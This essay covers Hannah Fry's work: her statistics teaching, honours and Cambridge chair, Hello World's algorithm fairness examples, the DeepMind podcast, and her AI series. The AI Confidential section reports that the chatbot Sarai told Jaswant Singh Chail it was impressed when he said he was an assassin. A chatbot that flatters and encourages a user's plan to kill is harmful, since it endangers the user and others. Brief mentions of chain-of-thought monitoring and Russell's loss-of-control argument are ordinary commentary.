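P(phone | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The machine is still useful, because a flagged present is more than three times as likely to be a phone as one picked at random. But its 80% accuracy would mean an 80% chance that a flagged present is a phone only if half of the presents were phones. A machine that rejected every present would be 95% accurate and find no phones. For the same reason, most positive results in screening for a rare disease can be false even when the test is fairly good.

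Fry told Plus that this took days of writing and rehearsal and was the best explanation of the theorem she had ever given. By the time the numbers stopped adding up, the children were shouting to know which presents were phones. She thinks nobody would have remembered an equation on a board.

### Unvaccinated

Fry faced a much less willing audience in *Unvaccinated*, which BBC Two broadcast on 20 July 2022. About four million adults in the UK had not had a dose of a Covid vaccine during filming early that year. According to STV Studios' *Unvaccinated* (2022), Fry brought seven of them together under one roof to discuss their reasons, meet experts and look at the evidence. Progress Educational Trust's *Vaccine skeptics voice pregnancy and fertility worries in BBC2 documentary Unvaccinated* reports that none of them committed to having the vaccine.

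Anita Singh called the film patronising in The Daily Telegraph. She objected to a game of "jelly-bean roulette" that Fry used to explain statistics, and said it treated the participants like "six-year-olds". Jack Seale in The Guardian sympathised with Fry, and thought even watching the programme took a "near-saintly level of tolerance". The BBC's *Stage 1 complaints* (2022) records 133 complaints that the programme was biased in favour of vaccination.

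Singh's objection is more serious for Fry's method. Jelly beans are a prop like the wrapped presents, but the children at the Royal Institution badly wanted to solve the puzzle. The adults in the film had other worries, only some of which better arithmetic could settle. One pregnant participant, for example, distrusted the medical establishment because of her experience as a black person.

Besides its games, however, the film featured Asma Khalil, a professor of obstetrics, who met two participants worried about fertility and pregnancy (St George's, University of London, *BBC documentary Unvaccinated filmed at St George's*, 2022). Fry's later remarks on medical statistics partly support the criticism, though they were not a reply to Singh. She told the University of Cambridge (2024) that the usual approach was to "shout numbers at people", and that it would be better to start with how they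 feel about their future.

### Honours

Fry's main prizes are for communication. In 2018 she won the Christopher Zeeman Medal, which the London Mathematical Society and the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) award to mathematicians who promote the subject to the public. The citation singled out *Curious Cases*, saying it was "simply unheard of" for a science programme to compete so well with comedy and celebrity interviews.

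The Royal Society gave her its David Attenborough Award in 2024. According to IMA's *Professor Hannah Fry joins the University of Cambridge* (2024), she received it because she was the country's foremost populariser of mathematics and inspired young people to study maths and physics. She became president of the IMA the same year, for a two-year term in which she led its 60th-anniversary celebrations. The Royal Academy of Engineering made her an honorary fellow in 2022.

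In July 2026 Fry won the Leelavati Prize, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years for raising public awareness of mathematics. The citation in the Union's *Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026) praises her for reaching people far beyond the usual audience for science, without diminishing the subject.

### The Cambridge chair

Cambridge created its professorship of the public understanding of mathematics for this kind of work. Fry planned to make the university a centre of excellence in communicating mathematics, and the university quotes her as wanting to research "the best possible methods to communicate with people". She also hoped to supervise master's and PhD students.

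Medical statistics were to be one focus. At Cambridge's Winton Centre, which was based in the mathematics faculty until 2022, the statistician David Spiegelhalter had studied how to explain risk. Fry wanted to continue the centre's work with doctors and psychologists. Her interest was partly personal. After realising that she did not know how to interpret "9 out of 10", she explored what statistics mean to a patient in *Making Sense of Cancer*, a 2022 BBC film about her own diagnosis and treatment.

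Fry argues that communication is a moral duty for anyone whose work affects the public. Her practical reason is that people may change what they do when they hear a prediction about themselves, which makes the prediction less accurate. During the pandemic, modellers had to allow for the public's response to lockdown, which depended on how well scientists had explained the reasons for it. A good model can therefore fail because people misunderstand it. Her other reason is fairness. She wants people to feel that algorithms and automated decisions are "being done with them, rather than to them".

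The practical argument is strong for epidemics and crime, where people's behaviour feeds back into the model. The argument from fairness covers more cases but may require more than Fry says. Someone can understand an algorithm and still have no say in whether a council or a police force uses it. Working "with" people would mean letting their answers change the decision, which a broadcast can rarely do.

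Fry makes a different case for pure mathematics that has no effect on the public, which neither argument covers. She told Plus that mathematics departments were closing and that money for pure mathematics was becoming very hard to get, and she blames a lack of public appreciation. She says politicians will not be persuaded after the event, so they need to feel the value of mathematics beforehand. She remembers a professor telling her, "The world fears mathematicians, Hannah. Let's keep it that way." She sees her appointment as a sign that this attitude is changing.

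Since January 2025 Fry has become a fellow of Queens' College, completed her term at the IMA and started *The Rest Is Science*, which includes a monthly episode about cancer with the charity Cancer Research UK. Her most visible work in the post has been broadcasting, which clearly serves the aim of reaching more people. However, she cannot learn from audience figures which explanations work. To find out, she would need to test what people understand before and after an explanation, and whether they make better decisions as a result.

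## How she came to cover AI and Google DeepMind

Fry's book *Hello World: How to Be Human in the Age of the Machine* (2018) grew out of her Berlin talk and is about algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers follow to turn data into an answer or decision. Reviewing it for Physics World, Demming (2018) found it closer to an anthology of anecdotes than a single argument. Its examples range from software that imitates Bach to programs that look for tumours.

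Meyer, in a review also titled *Hello World*, sums up the argument of Fry's book as the view that algorithms work very well up to a point. Fry is interested in where that point lies and why people so often trust a machine beyond it.

### When to trust an algorithm

One of her examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers had programmed it to wait, sometimes for minutes, after it had chosen a move, and Kasparov could take the delay as a sign that the position was difficult for it. The machine's effect on him therefore depended on what he believed about it as well as on how well it played.

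Fry finds a more hopeful case in medicine. Software that examines tissue samples rarely misses a tumour but raises many false alarms, while pathologists miss some tumours but rarely mistake healthy tissue for cancer. It therefore makes sense for the software to search for possible tumours and the pathologist to decide which are cancer.

The hardest case concerns American courts that use algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one of these tools, COMPAS. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind it replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, although they seem contradictory.

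An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. Suppose also that the algorithm flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 do not. In the second it flags 200, of whom 120 reoffend and 80 do not. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group. But the algorithm has wrongly flagged 40% of the people who do not reoffend in the first group (200 of 500), and only 10% in the second (80 of 800).

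In general, if p is the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the algorithm catches, and v the share of its flags that are correct, then

false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If s and v are the same for both groups but p is different, the false alarm rates must differ. A court could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone in the first group, but a flag would then mean different things for different people. Better programming cannot remove the conflict unless the predictions become perfect, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The data also count only people whom the police catch again, a weakness the London riots model shared.

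Fry does not conclude that courts should go back to relying on judges alone. Penguin's *Hello World* presents a dilemma in which an algorithm is more consistent, but a human "can look you in the eye before passing sentence".

The book was shortlisted for the 2018 Baillie Gifford Prize and the Royal Society's science book prize, and a review quoted by Penguin Australia calls it "neither catastrophising nor pumped with boosterism". In 2020 it won Italy's Asimov Prize, for which school students judge popular science books.

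### The call for an oath

On 16 August 2019 The Guardian published Fry's proposal that mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields should take an equivalent of the doctors' Hippocratic oath (Sample, 2019, *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*). The pledge would commit them to think hard about how people might apply their work, and to pursue only work that at least does society no harm. Fry said that medical students learn ethics from the first day, while in mathematics "it's a bolt-on at best".

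A reply in The Conversation proposed settling for "a little more data literacy" instead of an oath. Data literacy helps people affected by an algorithm to question it, while an oath is meant to restrain those who build it.

*Hippocratic Oaths for Mathematicians?* points out that medical students in Germany swear no oath, which suggests that the training Fry wants matters more than the ceremony. An oath would also help little with the court algorithm, because choosing either kind of fairness harms someone, though it might make the designer tell the court that there was a choice.

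### Seven years of the podcast

DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, launched its podcast, presented by Fry, on the same day as the Guardian report. Writing for the company in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) said that people at science festivals and talks kept asking what AI was and whether it was safe, and that the series would answer these questions.

It is unclear how the company recruited her, or who approached whom. *DeepMind* (2019), a page by Whistledown, which produced the first series for Google, says only that she was the host because of her talent for making technical subjects accessible. *Hello World* had made her an obvious candidate, which may be why she was chosen.

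The podcast's first series had eight parts. Fry played StarCraft II, a video game that researchers used to test their systems, and the series ended with her long interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. A second series of nine episodes began on 25 January 2022. DeepMind said it took six months to record and included more than 30 interviews. The podcast returned in August 2024, and its 2025 run finished in December with episodes featuring Shane Legg, another co-founder, and then Hassabis.

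Fry has continued to present the podcast in 2026. Google DeepMind released nine episodes between March and 24 November and names her in the descriptions of four, including the two most recent. The other five descriptions name no presenter, but the company still advertises the whole podcast as hers, so she probably presented most or all of them.

### What her guests have told her about AGI

Much of the podcast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the mental tasks that people can. In 2019 Fry asked Hassabis about his career and his worries. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) promoted the episode partly as an explanation of "why AI keeps him up at night", so the company was willing to advertise his fears as well as his hopes.

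By 2022 the conversation had turned to how to build AGI. In DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), Hassabis explains why he thinks AGI is possible and why he is optimistic that AI can help with many of the world's major problems. When the podcast returned in 2024, its publicity included the question "Is AI overhyped?" Hassabis answered that August that people expected too much of AI in the near term and still underestimated it in the long term. This answer is convenient for the head of an AI company, because a disappointing product does not count against it. But people often misjudge new technologies in this way, and progress since then has favoured his claim about the long term.

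The December 2025 interview with Legg covered the reasoning in the most depth. He had long given a 50% chance of a "minimal" AGI, able to do the mental tasks that people can typically do, by 2028. According to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, an online summary of the episode, he also said that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit.

Legg based his argument on physics. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can use 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. Signals in the brain travel at around 30 metres per second, and light in a fibre-optic cable is millions of times faster. Brain cells fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a chip runs at billions of cycles a second. The comparison is good evidence that physics allows something more intelligent than a person. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it, since computers in the 1990s already had much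 faster signals than a brain and were not intelligent.

Legg also discussed safety, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He proposed that an AI system should reason slowly through an ethical problem rather than react to it, and that people could then check its reasoning. This works only if the written reasoning accurately describes how the system reached its decision. A July 2026 episode covered this problem in a discussion of "chain of thought monitoring", the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

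In November 2026 Fry met Koray Kavukcuoglu, now Google's chief AI architect, whom she had first interviewed for the 2019 series. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and why real-world products are essential to building AGI. The claim about products may be true, since products show researchers where a system fails. But it also means that the research Google values most requires the products Google sells, so listeners would benefit from hearing someone dispute the claim.

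### "No hype. No spin"

The podcast's listing, *Google DeepMind* (2019), includes the line "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition." It lists Fry as the creator and the company as the copyright holder. The credits in Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* include thanks to "our talented presenter" and end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". They list Emma Yousif as commissioner and producer, and she also co-wrote the company's announcement of the second series (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022). The company therefore chose the presenter, helped produce the podcast and supplied most of the guests.

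In return Fry got access that few journalists have. She could visit the laboratories, talk to researchers who seldom give interviews, and question the same leaders over several years. Her programme recorded their earlier predictions, so anyone can compare what Kavukcuoglu said in 2019 with what he said in 2026.

Some episodes are more candid than advertising would be. DeepMind says one from 2022 explains why some robotics demonstrations "are faking it", and another covers fairness and the lack of diversity in AI. According to notes to the second series, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Google DeepMind*, language models raise "significant ethical challenges". The 2026 episodes cover security flaws in AI agents and the limits of looking inside a model to see how it works.

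These are mostly problems of the whole field, but DeepMind's own conduct is a more awkward subject. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind's summary of Fry's 2019 episode on practical uses of AI mentions saving people's sight and fighting climate change, but not this ruling. Fry may still have raised it in the recording, and it would have been a natural topic for her because her oath was about what technologists do to the public.

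The reception was friendly at first. *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), an American Mathematical Society blog post, described feeling "extremely excited" about the launch. Hassabis hoped listeners would get a feeling for "just how exhilarating an endeavour it is". That is a reasonable hope for a chief executive, but it fits poorly with a promise of no hype.

The podcast is a very good source for what the people building these systems believe, but a much weaker one for whether they are right. Fry is usually the only participant who doesn't work for the company, so even when she asks a tough question, no outside expert is there to challenge the employee's answer.

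### The Future with Hannah Fry

Her work for other outlets does include those outside experts. *The Future with Hannah Fry* began on Bloomberg's channels on 22 February 2023, and Bloomberg Media's *All-New Bloomberg Originals series "The Infinite Explorer with Hannah Fry" Premieres Monday* (2025) reports that the series won a News and Documentary Emmy for science and technology coverage. BBC Two showed the same series in 2026. Middleton's *BBC buys Bloomberg Original From TVF International with Hannah Fry* (2026) reports that the BBC had bought all 12 episodes, to show six from 13 May and six in the autumn.

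The episode on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, appeared online in September 2024, a month after the podcast returned. Recall's summary of the episode, *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024), begins with gorillas, which shared an ancestor with humans about ten million years ago. Humans became the more intelligent species, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Fry's guests, has long used this example to argue that people could end up in the same position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

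One objection is that people can choose what kind of machine to build, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Russell answers that nobody knows how to give a machine an aim that stays safe when the machine is cleverer than its designers. His argument doesn't prove that disaster is likely, but it puts the burden on the designers to show that they can keep control.

Another guest, the roboticist Sergey Levine, thought that AI might reach superintelligence only when it could interact physically with the world. His view looked less secure by the time BBC viewers saw the programme, because an AI system with no body had just settled the Navier–Stokes question, which concerns the equations in Fry's own thesis. The programme was by then two years old, a long time for one about AI, but The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) still welcomed it as a "deep dive" and judged her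 to be on much firmer ground than in *The Celebrity Traitors*, the game show in which she had just appeared.

### AI Confidential

Fry turned from the people who build AI to the people it affects in *AI Confidential*, a three-part series that began on BBC Two on 23 February 2026. Academics from The Open University worked on the series from the start of development.

The first episode is about Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. TV Guide's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* says that he and a chatbot called Sarai exchanged 5,000 messages in three weeks and declared their love for each other. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

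It is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that he was psychotic by the time of the attack but had thought about killing before he became ill. Most likely the chatbot encouraged an idea he already had, when a friend would have been horrified.

The second episode is about who is responsible when a driverless car kills someone. According to Serie Schedule's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, it covers the first time one killed a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second, so it had more than 100 metres of warning, and a car braking hard from that speed needs only about 26 metres to stop.

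Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms. As with the court algorithm, this meant choosing between two kinds of error. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber faced no criminal charge. Fry's oath is aimed at decisions like that delay, which engineers make long before anyone is hurt.

The third episode looks at algorithms in American healthcare through the case of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

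The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026) called the first episode "absorbing" and took its message to be that AI is stealing people's souls. Cases like these show that a harm can happen, but not how common it is. Millions of people talk to chatbots, and very few of them attack anyone.

### How her own views have changed

Fry's own remarks are milder than that review. In an interview about the series, BBC Science Focus' *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, she said of romance with an AI, "I wouldn’t do it, but I don’t think it’s that weird". She sees a spectrum of such relationships rather than a single danger. She also uses AI for everyday things. She told The Times in February 2026 that she photographs herself and asks ChatGPT how to fix her make-up.

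Her emphasis on the larger risks has clearly changed. In *Hello World* she wrote that worrying about evil AI was a bit like worrying about overcrowding on Mars, a comparison that comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. She pointed out that nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as a hedgehog. Russell has replied to the Mars comparison that the situation is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe.

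Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC inspired GetPodcast's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, a radio episode in which Fry and Adam Rutherford discussed whether people can make a superintelligent machine share human values. Three years later she interviewed Russell, and by 2026 she was asking Google's chief AI architect about machines that improve themselves.

These programmes show that Fry no longer treats the question as one for the distant future, though choosing the subject does not prove that she now shares Russell's fears. Her older concern has changed much less. In both the courtroom chapter of 2018 and the driverless car film of 2026, she asks who chose how the machine would fail and who has to live with the result.
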